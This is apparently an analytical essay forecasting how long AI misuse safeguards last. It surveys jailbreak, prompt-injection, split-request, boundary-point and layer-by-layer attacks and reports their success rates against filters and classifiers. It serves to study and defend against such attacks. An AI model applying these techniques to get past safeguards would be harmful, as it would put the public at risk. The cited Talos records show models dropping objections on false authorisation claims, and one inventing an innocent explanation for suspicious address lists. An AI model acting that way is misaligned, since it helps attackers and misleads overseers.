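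The paper also proves a theorem about the limits of filters that check the model's answers. The theorem holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model, but only if the harm is hard to recognise from the text, as with a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. The paper accepts that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem is no reason to give up on filters that block plainly written instructions for a weapon.

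### A proof gives no price and no date

None of these results shows how much effort an evasion takes or when someone will find one. *LLM Censorship* includes an extreme case in which a model is allowed only two outputs. A user could still extract a forbidden answer one binary digit at a time by treating the two outputs as 0 and 1. At eight digits per character, an answer of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 separate conversations, which would give the developer plenty of time to notice the leak.

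Impossibility proofs give forecasters a reason to doubt that a language filter will last forever, but estimating whether its chance of failing in a given month is 1% or 50% requires measurement. A proof would have applied equally well to the model that the UK AI Security Institute broke in ten minutes and to the one that took seven hours.

### Split-up requests in a benchmark

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) introduced an attack that combines a weak model that refuses nothing with a strong one that refuses harmful requests. The weak model breaks a harmful task into harmless questions, the strong model answers them, and the weak model puts the answers together.

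Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They needed questions that a weak model gets wrong, a strong model without safeguards can answer, and a well-guarded model refuses. They started with 4,800 machine-written candidates and ended up with only 50 biology questions, plus some on cybersecurity. The table shows the share of biology questions an attacker got right with at most 12 calls to the strong model per question. The questions are multiple choice, so some right answers are lucky guesses.

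| Strong model | Asked directly | Best ordinary jailbreak | Split-up requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting questions into harmless-looking parts had its largest advantage against GPT-5, which resisted ordinary jailbreaks best. GPT-5 refused nearly all the original questions but answered about 48% of the parts. This suggests that splitting will become relatively more useful to attackers as refusal training improves, although four models and 50 questions are a small sample. The attackers gained less on the cybersecurity questions.

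Brown and colleagues then tested whether a defender could detect these attacks. They measured detection with AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A standard filter that judged one prompt at a time scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on split-up requests. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76, but split-up requests were still harder to detect.

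Tracking each user over time helped, but how much depended on the model that judged the prompts. The defence stored the 30 most suspicious prompts from a user's history and had a model judge them together. This raised the score only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the small trained filter, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with a general model about nine times larger. That supports the prediction in the table that stronger monitors will offset some of the attackers' gains.

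An attacker can respond by adding harmless questions. If the defence stores only the most recent prompts, enough harmless ones will push out the suspicious ones. Storing the most suspicious prompts makes this harder, but adding many harmless questions still caused many more false alarms. False alarms are a serious problem when attackers are rare. Suppose 10 users in a million are attackers, and a monitor catches 9 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. The developer would have to investigate about 10,000 innocent people to find the 9 attackers.

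The defence also needs to know which prompts come from the same person. An attacker could spread the parts over several accounts, which Brown and colleagues did not test. They argue that opening accounts costs money and may leave a pattern of its own. They also cite a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, whose operators split their intrusions into requests that each looked plausible on its own. Anthropic identified and banned the accounts, so account-level defences sometimes work against real attackers.

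Newer results look better for the defender. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors that read the whole record of an AI agent's work, and the better ones scored about 0.95 on split-up tasks. But the monitors that judged the agent's actions raised their first alarm at the right time, between the first harmful step and the completion of the goal, in only 33 to 50% of harmful cases. Most mistimed alarms came too early, often over preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves. The benchmark also has no attackers trying to avoid the monitor, so a developer would probably score below 0.95 in practice.

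### A classifier retrained with every new model

Suppose a developer builds a new classifier from each new model it releases. In the table, this counts as a maintained classifier. Its protection holds while retraining keeps pace, but retraining on schedule doesn't guarantee that.

The classifier still has to recognise harm in language, and its ability to do so depends on its size. The developer could use the full new model as the classifier, which would give the classifier as much computing power as the model it protects. The time-lock argument about prompts would then no longer apply. But processing a request could cost about twice as much, and an attack that works on the model might also work on a classifier built from it. Ball and colleagues also ask how anyone would make such a powerful classifier trustworthy.

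To save money, the developer is more likely to train a small classifier with the large model's help, so the gap returns in every generation. If the main model's computing power grows tenfold and the classifier's only doubles, the gap becomes five times wider, even though the classifier is new.

A classifier that uses little compute might avoid this by reading the model's internal activity, which a separate filter cannot access, as *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) notes. When a model decodes a hidden request, some trace of the meaning may appear in that activity, and the classifier could look for the trace without having to decode the request. The proofs by Ball and colleagues don't rule out this approach, because they assume a filter without access to the internals, but they don't show that it works either. Attackers may also find ways to disguise the internal activity.

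The developer hosts the classifier, so it can watch for people practising attacks and repair the classifier between releases. Each retraining should also stop some of the techniques attackers have collected from working. Retraining won't stop attackers who split a harmful request into harmless parts, though, because a classifier that judges one message at a time will approve each part.

Protection would therefore probably fall during each generation and recover, at least partly, when the new classifier arrives. Forecasting the level of protection requires knowing how the classifier's computing power compares with the model's, whether the classifier considers a user's history, and how long after each model release the new classifier comes into use. If a model comes out in January and its classifier in March, the old classifier guards the new model for two months, and the record of fixed filters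 is the better guide to protection during that period.

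## Prompts, refusal training and fixed filters under adaptive attack

The longest record of fixed defences under attack comes from image recognition, where researchers were breaking each other's defences years before ChatGPT. An adversarial example is an image with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Defending against these images is much like blocking jailbreaks, because in both cases the attacker chooses the input after the defender has finished the defence.

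### Defences against adversarial images

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) covers ten methods of detecting altered images, taken from seven papers of the previous year. Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten. One method trained the classifier to put altered images in their own category, and caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about it. When Carlini and Wagner designed the attack with the detector in mind, it succeeded every time, and the images needed only about 10% more alteration than before.

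Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel slightly to push the classifier furthest towards a mistake. Some defences add a step that makes the gradient useless, such as a random change to the image. The classifier's mistakes are still there, but the usual attack can't find them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, relied on this effect. They worked around it, for example by using a smooth approximation of the added step, and broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partially. The nine were all the defences at the conference that claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model, apart from those with a mathematical proof.

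Adversarial training, in which the developer keeps generating new attacks on the model during training and teaches it to resist them, held up best. A model trained this way still classified 47% of a standard set of small photographs correctly under attack.

These defences kept failing even after their inventors began testing them more thoroughly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that almost no defence papers used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences and got past all of them, with simpler attacks than the inventors had tried. Many inventors had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. No single attack worked on all thirteen, so a standard test would not have solved the problem.

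Across the three papers, attacks at least partially broke 30 of 32 defences. That share is probably somewhat higher than it would be for defences in general, because researchers are less likely to write papers about attacks that fail.

Researchers broke these defences quickly. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Athalye and colleagues presented their attacks at a conference three months after the one where the defences appeared. Even three months overstates the delay, because Athalye and colleagues had posted their paper in February 2018, before either conference met. Of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in February 2020, one dated from 2018, seven from 2019 and five from 2020, so the delays ranged from almost nothing to about two years. These delays are upper limits on how long the defences could have withstood a serious attack, because they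 include the time before anybody tried one.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training still holds up in tests, but that it works poorly on large models, doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack and makes classifiers less accurate on ordinary images.

### Public jailbreaks after ChatGPT's launch

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and people began sharing ways around its refusal training almost immediately. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted on Reddit, Discord and several websites between December 2022 and December 2023, and grouped them into 131 families of similar prompts. The earliest of the large families told ChatGPT to play a character who ignores the rules. Its first prompt appeared on 8 January 2023, 39 days after launch. If that prompt worked about as well as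 later versions, ChatGPT's original safeguards went at most 39 days without a public universal jailbreak.

About 91% of families had fewer than nine prompts, and these circulated for 42 days on average. The eleven larger families circulated for 208 days on average, which is an underestimate because people were still sharing three of them when the data end in December 2023. People can also keep sharing a prompt after it stops working, so circulation time doesn't measure how long a prompt was effective.

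Shen and colleagues therefore tested jailbreak prompts from the large families on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. The average success rate was 69% on the March 2023 version, 67% on the June version and 10% on the November version. The jailbreaks kept working through at least one model update, and the version that stopped most of them came about ten months after the first large family appeared.

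OpenAI's November fix seems to have detected the wording of known jailbreaks rather than the harm in a request. The new version refused even to add 1 and 1 if the question came inside an old jailbreak. When the researchers put typos in 10% of the words, the best prompt's success rate rose from 48% to 86%. Rewording a prompt until it worked better than the original usually took fewer than ten attempts.

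Some jailbreaks also reach public forums long after they are first used, so a forecaster who relies on those forums will date them too late. One family of jailbreaks took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, and its users had asked each other not to post it publicly, to avoid detection.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a filter becomes less effective if nobody updates it. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests from February to December 2023, partly from Shen and colleagues' collection. They trained a filter on the first month of data and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Weekly retraining prevented most of this increase.

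In Piet and colleagues' study, a filter still caught more than 94% of jailbreaks after nine months. But they assumed that attackers didn't know about the filter or design prompts to get past it, so the 5.5% it missed reflects only changes in which jailbreaks were popular. By contrast, someone trying to get past OpenAI's November fix undid it with typos in minutes.

### The Attacker Moves Second

Researchers kept publishing defences for language models, and mostly tested them on fixed lists of old attacks. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 of these defences with methods tuned to each one (*The Attacker Moves Second*). Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original tests. The tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

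Each attack repeats a loop: propose some inputs, score how close each comes to working, keep the best, and use them to propose more. The researchers ran the loop in four ways:

- **Gradients.** A program calculates which words to change, much as in the attacks on images.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacking model makes five attempts in a row, sees the response and score each time, and learns from the results of many such sessions.
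- **Search.** A language model rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, and a second model grades the new ones.
- **People.** More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes.

Three of the defences modify the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted material. Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. The third, RPO, adds an automatically optimised prompt to block jailbreaks. Gradient-based attacks on it succeeded 96% of the time, and reinforcement learning attacks succeeded 98% of the time.

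Another three defences train the model on examples of attacks. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded on every test case against both Circuit Breakers, which is meant to stop jailbreaks, and StruQ, meant to stop prompt injections. Fixed prompt injections had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, but the search attack reached 96%.

Four of the defenses are filters that screen the model's inputs or outputs. Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor each failed at least 90% of the time when guarding Gemini 2.5 Pro, while PIGuard failed 71% of the time.

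The last two defenses depend on a secret. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a hidden key while reading untrusted text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of tampering. The attack got past it in every case. MELON runs an AI agent a second time with a different, hidden request and looks for actions that appear in both runs. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time on one model without information about MELON, and 95% of the time once the attacker had a description of how it works. Hiding MELON's design therefore gave some protection, but an attacker can learn the design from the published paper.

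The table shows results for seven of the defences, each tested with two models on tasks where an agent reads material containing a prompt injection. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed with the defence in place.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search attack | Ordinary tasks completed by Gemini |
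|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini even with no defence, so a company that tested a useless filter on this model would have concluded that the filter blocked every attack. The 1% figure for Spotlighting has a similar problem, because it comes from a model that already had MetaSecAlign's training. On Gemini, Spotlighting barely changed the fixed attack's success rate.

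Some of the defences seem to help a little. Spotlighting and PIGuard reduced the search attack's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to just under 50%, though Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would overcome this too. Gemini also completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard.

People were better attackers than the search program. Contest participants collectively beat every challenge, including all 29 scenarios that the program also attempted, while the program succeeded on 69% of those 29. The comparison isn't quite fair, because hundreds of people tried and the program had only one run. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75%.

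Other tests also found that defences do worse under adaptive attack, though by varying amounts. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which adaptive attacks got past all eight prompt injection defences tested, each more than half the time. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), switching from fixed to adaptive attacks raised the highest attack success rate, averaged across defences on a small model, from 21.7% to 41.8%. A forecaster who sees a near-zero attack success rate from a fixed test should assume that the real rate is much higher, but not that it is always 95%. Fixed tests will probably keep producing near-zero rates, as *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) found in November that adaptive testing of defences for web-browsing agents was still limited.

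### Why tuning to known attacks fails

A filter trained on examples learns whatever separates those examples from ordinary text. Many old prompt injections explicitly tell the model to ignore its instructions, so a filter can score very well by detecting such commands. Many of the successful attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* looked like routine office messages, and the filter could have blocked them only by also blocking many real ones.

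This way of learning is good enough for most uses of machine learning. A program that recognises 99% of last year's handwritten postcodes will recognise about 99% of this year's, because nobody changes their handwriting to confuse it. But an attacker searches for the 1% of disguises that a filter misses, and can reuse the first one that works for every request. A filter that stops 99% of disguises may therefore stop nothing that this attacker sends. Training on more examples makes the search longer, but the attacker still needs to find only one working disguise.

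Adversarial training did better on images because the developer kept attacking the latest version of the model, so the examples never became a fixed list. This is harder to do for language models because attacking them takes more compute. Changing an image's pixels by tiny amounts takes little, but one well-known gradient attack on language models takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a string of about 20 word fragments. Developers can't easily repeat that thousands of times during training. If automated attacks come to need less compute, developers will be able to train against stronger ones, so better attack tools could eventually make refusal training more durable as well as easier to break.

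One fixed filter survived adaptive attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups by an automated attacker that tried to make models reveal secrets. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used ordinary code to check each response before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. By the rule of three, that puts the leak rate below about 1 in 5,000 for further attacks like these.

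This filter probably survived because its developer knew the secrets in advance, so the filter didn't have to recognise harm in open-ended language. An encoded secret might still get past it, and the result doesn't apply to filters for dangerous knowledge.

### What ordinary attackers do

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken and deliberately didn't measure how hard it was. They assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power. Their reinforcement learning attack used a model without safety training and ran 32 sessions for each test case. Their search attack on filters had access to the filter's confidence in each decision, which a commercial service might well hide. The researchers also told the companies whose models they used in the contest about their work, while a criminal would risk losing accounts.

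Some of the jump from 1% to 95% comes from repeated attempts. The fixed attack used one standard template, while the search attack had up to 800 queries for each scenario and counted as a success if any of them worked. In the contest, the share of individual submissions that worked was much lower. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions worked without MELON and 0.4% with it. At those rates an attacker would need about 250 tries instead of 9, which matters if the provider closes suspicious accounts. The rates are noisy, though, and on another task submissions worked more often with PromptGuard than without it.

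However, the search attack rarely needed all its queries. When it succeeded, the median number of queries was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. At one query a minute, 110 queries take less than two hours. But these were injections for one particular task, and a universal jailbreak would probably take longer.

Real attackers often don't need advanced techniques. In August 2026, *Keep going bro you've got this*, from Cisco's threat research group Talos, described records of criminals and other hackers using AI coding tools such as Claude Code and Gemini. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or other advanced tricks. Most of the attackers got what they wanted by saying they owned the target system or had permission to test it, or by calling the work a hacking competition. Some also split risky tasks across several sessions. One wrote a false claim of authorisation into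 the model's long-term memory so he didn't have to repeat it.

In one case, a model objected that a bulk email scheme was close to phishing. The operator replied that the addresses belonged to his own former users, and the model dropped its objection though he gave no proof. It also invented an innocent explanation for the names of the address lists, but other records contradicted this explanation. In another case, a model began to resist someone building a tool for flooding websites with traffic, but only after it had written a working version.

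Some refusals held. Several models required proof of authorisation, and one kept refusing to help find weaknesses in an app that handled cryptocurrency. The attacker in that case switched to an uncensored model, which did the work.

Researchers found the Talos records because the attackers had accidentally exposed them online (Axios, *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026), so the sample probably leaves out more careful attackers, and Talos gives no overall refusal rate. The records also concern hacking, where security professionals need help with the same tasks as criminals. Claims of permission would probably work less well for biological weapons, where few people have a legitimate reason to ask.

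With those limits, the records fill part of the gap left by Nasr and colleagues, who showed what a determined attacker with a large budget could do to a good defence. An ordinary attacker will use the easiest method that works, and for hacking in 2026 that was often a single false sentence.

### How long an unmaintained safeguard lasts

Suppose a developer protects a popular model only with a system prompt, refusal training or a fixed filter, and never updates these. A reasonable range for the time from release to a public universal jailbreak is zero to about three months. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is at the bottom of the range, because a public jailbreak for its predecessor worked on it unchanged. ChatGPT's original safeguards lasted at most 39 days. The top of the range comes from MetaSecAlign, which was published in July 2025 and which Nasr and colleagues broke that October.

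This range is a judgement from very few cases, and a forecaster should allow perhaps a one in ten chance that the safeguard lasts longer. The UK AI Security Institute needed seven hours to break a newer model, which suggests that refusal training has improved since 2022. But seven hours of expert work is still very little when thousands of people are trying to jailbreak a model. Attack tools have improved too, including the institute's automated technique from February 2026.

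A safeguard's estimated lifetime can be much longer under a different standard of failure. If a filter counts as failing only when it misses more than 5% of the jailbreaks in general circulation, the result from Piet and colleagues suggests that it lasts about nine months. That estimate comes from one filter in one year and applies only while attackers aren't targeting the filter.

A safeguard on an obscure product may also go a year or more without a known break. StruQ was published in February 2024, 20 months before the attack by Nasr and colleagues. Most of that time probably reflects attackers' lack of interest, so once the product becomes worth attacking, a break might take only hours or days. If a model accepts hacking requests when users falsely claim permission, its safeguard against those requests is ineffective from the start.

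## Classifiers that are watched and repaired

A developer that runs classifiers on its own servers can retrain them after somebody gets past them, whereas a fixed filter stays broken. The developer can also watch for people who keep trying to get past the classifiers. How long such a safeguard protects a model therefore depends on how fast both the developer and attackers work. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, have one of the fullest public records of attack and repair.

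### Training from written rules

The "constitution" is a list of rules about what the model may and may not discuss. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but forbid recipes for mustard gas. Claude uses the rules to write a large set of harmless and harmful questions and answers. The researchers then translate examples into other languages and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks. They train one classifier to check users' messages and another to check the model's answers.

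Working from rules should make repairs quicker. When attackers find a gap, the developer can edit the rules and generate new training examples without first collecting hundreds of real attacks.

For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share that worked from 86% to 4.4%. They required 23.7% more compute and raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, though in a sample of 5,000 conversations that increase could have been chance. Anthropic generated the prompts in advance, so the test doesn't cover attackers who adjust to what the classifiers block.

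### A week of attacks without repairs

The 3,700-hour bounty did include such attackers. It was a public contest, held from 3 to 10 February 2025, in which 339 people tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak. Another was borderline, because that participant had to feed the model parts of one answer and rework the technique for some of the other questions.

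If failure means getting all eight answers by any method, there were four failures, and the estimated rate is one per 925 hours instead of one per 3,700.

Unlike real attackers, the participants could learn from an automated grader whether each answer was detailed enough. Somebody making a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, they might have lasted longer than they did in the contest, because Anthropic could have banned some of the participants and closed the gaps that others found.

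### The two-stage successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to fix two weaknesses that further testing had exposed. Attackers could scatter pieces of a request through harmless material, or get the model to answer in code words that seemed innocent to a classifier that checked only the answer. These disguises also made the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of advanced science fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. The difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that weakens the answers less.

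The first change was to have one classifier read the question and the answer together. Red-teamers found 2 serious flaws in 226,000 queries to this version, compared with 13 in 695,000 to the old one. A flaw counted as serious if it let red-teamers get answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The new classifier more than halved the rate of serious flaws per query, but it needed 50% more compute.

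To reduce computation, the researchers split the work into two stages. The first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity. For each word fragment it writes, the model computes thousands of numbers that it would normally discard. The probe multiplies these numbers by weights learned in training and adds them up to get a score for harmfulness. It averages the scores over several word fragments so that a single unusually high score doesn't block an innocent answer. Because the model has already computed the numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. In one worked example, it needs about 20,000 times less computation than a small separate classifier.

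If the score is high enough, the exchange goes to the second stage, a stronger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The system then combines the two scores with nearly equal weights to decide whether to block the exchange. The probe can flag exchanges readily because a false alarm leads only to a second check, which the user never notices.

Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges for a second check, and the full system flagged 0.05% as harmful. Anthropic estimates the extra compute at roughly 1%.

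The probe also makes different mistakes from the separate classifier, so the two together caught more jailbreaks than either alone. The probe is encouraging for anyone worried that a small filter will fall behind a stronger model, because it uses the stronger model's own internal representation of a request.

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one serious flaw, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. The lack of a universal jailbreak is weak evidence of improvement, because at the first system's rate of one per 3,700 hours, the testers would have had a 63% chance of finding none. The count of serious flaws is a little more informative. At the first system's rate, the testers would have expected 3.7 flaws in their 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The final system is probably stronger than the first, but these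 tests don't show by how much.

Cunningham and colleagues also mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, although bounty participants had found none. The experts needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### Cheap queries that set off alarms

With boundary point jailbreaking, the UK AI Security Institute's automated technique from February 2026, the attacker sees only whether the classifier blocked each query. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues used it to produce universal jailbreaks against two leading systems (*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, 2026). The scores in the table measure how many specific technical details the model's answers contained, on biological questions that were not used to develop the attack.

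| Target | Version attacked | Queries | Cost | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27 November 2025 | 660,000 | $330 | 25.5%, or 68% with some further prompting |
| OpenAI's input classifier on GPT-5 | 6–7 November 2025 | 800,000 | $210 | 75.6% |

These prices cover only running the attack, so a criminal couldn't get the same result just by spending $330. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* explains that the technique took months of research, and that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The institute also used accounts that were exempt from bans.

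The attack on Claude probably hit an older version of the classifiers, because Anthropic's trial of the two-stage system began on 1 December, four days after the date in the table. So the result doesn't establish whether the two-stage system would withstand the same attack.

The number of queries is the best reason to think a developer could stop this attack, because an attacker who learns only from being blocked has to be blocked many times. If the classifier flagged just 10% of the 660,000 queries, the attacker would get 66,000 flags, whereas an ordinary customer at the 0.05% rate would get one per 2,000 exchanges. If the developer closed any account after 20 flags, the attacker would need about 3,300 accounts. The classifier can't easily stop the attack by judging each query alone, because the attacker keeps adjusting the queries until one gets through. UK AISI therefore recommends monitoring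 for suspicious patterns across queries. Both companies have also added defences against this technique.

Monitoring across queries requires a record of them, and many businesses don't want an AI company to keep their data. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, September 2026) reports on a system that combines automated misuse monitoring with zero data retention. This may satisfy those customers, but a developer that keeps no data presumably can't search last month's traffic for a technique it learned about today.

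Skilled testers still broke leading systems quickly that year. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, describes the new technique as the start of an era of easier jailbreaks. In April 2026 the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. It had needed seven hours for the better defended of the two earlier models that Davies described, so the 40-fold improvement between those two did not continue with GPT-5.5.

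### Attacking one layer at a time

A developer that combines several safeguards hopes that an attacker will have to beat all of them together. Suppose that each of three layers lets through one attempt in 100. An attacker who has to get past all three at once, and can't tell which one blocked each attempt, might need about a million attempts, while one who can tell could work on one layer at a time and might need only about 300.

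In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on a system they built from public models, with one classifier for the user's message and another for the answer. An ordinary attack based on persuasion never succeeded on a set of clearly harmful requests. A staged attack, which develops a separate jailbreak for each layer and then combines them, succeeded on 71% of the requests.

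The researchers also developed a staged attack on a different system that they controlled fully, and then used it on the original target. It succeeded on 33% of the requests. This version worries me more as a forecasting matter

because it needed only about 40 queries per request to the target, too few for the monitoring that could catch the boundary-point attack. It would not work, however, on classifiers that check an answer while the model is still writing it, as Anthropic's do.

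The test system was weaker than a commercial one in some ways, but its settings favoured the defender. The classifiers were so strict that they refused 15% of harmless requests, which few customers would tolerate.

McKenzie and colleagues advise developers to make all refusals look alike, so that attackers can't tell which layer they have reached. They found that attackers could see this directly with Claude Opus 4 and could infer it with GPT-5. The advice conflicts with being open with customers. For example, when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to an older model. An attacker can probably also learn from this what blocked the request.

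### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. CNAS reports that before the launch, the UK institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. But Anthropic reported that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, so this one presumably worked on too narrow a range of requests to count as universal.

Within days of the launch, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had got past the model's safeguards. The officials worried that the method could give people information useful for cyberattacks, and they considered the source highly credible. CNAS reports that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. On 12 June the department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic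 had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut the model down for everyone.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that it had received only verbal evidence of it. As the company understood it, the method was to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Security staff do this every day, and other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass.

After reviewing the Amazon report, Anthropic said that the model had identified several software vulnerabilities and had written code showing how to exploit one of them. Every other model that Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it argued that the bypass had let through only requests within this margin.

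Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted an argument that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that removing the ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs. If that is right, no classifier could fully block the technique without also blocking legitimate work. The government still had reason to worry, because someone who learns where a flaw is can exploit it as well as fix it. But if other models already gave the same help, the bypass added little danger.

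Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the model returned the next day. The new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

The 99% figure applies to one technique as Amazon described it. An attacker who changes the technique might do much better, just as people undid OpenAI's 2023 fix with typos. The extra refusals also matter for forecasting, because a developer that loosens a classifier to please its customers could reopen a gap it had closed. Anthropic has said it will keep working to reduce these refusals.

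### Updates and repairs that may not hold

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The pause prevents one cause of declining effectiveness, the release of a stronger model that older classifiers can't handle, but it doesn't help with models already on sale.

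According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (December 2026), a summary on a Greek technology site, a security researcher disclosed several jailbreaks in July, and two of them worked on Claude. Anthropic marked them as resolved. Shortly before the company's stock market flotation, the researcher retried one of them, Inception, and found that exactly the same prompts worked.

This is one researcher's claim, and the dates are unclear. The Hacker News (2025) had already described a jailbreak called Inception in April 2025, and CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, listed Claude among the products affected. If it is the same technique, it had been public for more than a year by July 2026. It is also unclear which safeguard failed. The researcher's jailbreaks produced instructions for petrol bombs and methamphetamine, which classifiers for weapons of mass destruction may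 not cover, and advice on uranium enrichment, which they should cover. The evidence is too uncertain to count as a confirmed break of the classifiers, but it is a good reason to ask when somebody last retested a jailbreak that a developer calls resolved.

A new version of a model can also be easier to jailbreak than the old one. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran automated attacks on Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and added Fable 5.1 some months later. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judging models rated the answer harmful. Over 15,652 matched attempts per model, 2.72% succeeded against Fable 5, 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1, the newest.

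Most of the difference between the two Fable models came from simple persuasion, in which the attacker rewords a request once and gets no feedback. It worked 0.42% of the time on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. Fixed disguises such as ciphers almost never worked on the two models tested against them. Fable 5.1 faced a newer attacking model, which may explain part of its worse result, and the test left out the filters and monitoring around a commercial product. Still, an update may not make a safeguard last longer. Fable 5.1 did slightly better than Fable 5 on attacks involving child safety, so the same update can strengthen protection in one area and weaken it in another.

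### Detection, retraining and release

To repair a classifier, the developer has to learn about the break, retrain the classifier and deploy the new version. Retraining may be the easiest of these steps. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a developer could block a whole type of jailbreak after seeing a single example of it.

Researchers tested six types of jailbreak against three models. They used a language model to write about 1,000 jailbreaks similar to each example, then retrained a filter on them. New attacks of the same type then succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and variants the filter had not seen succeeded less than 1/15 as often. The retrained filter also refused harmless requests slightly more often.

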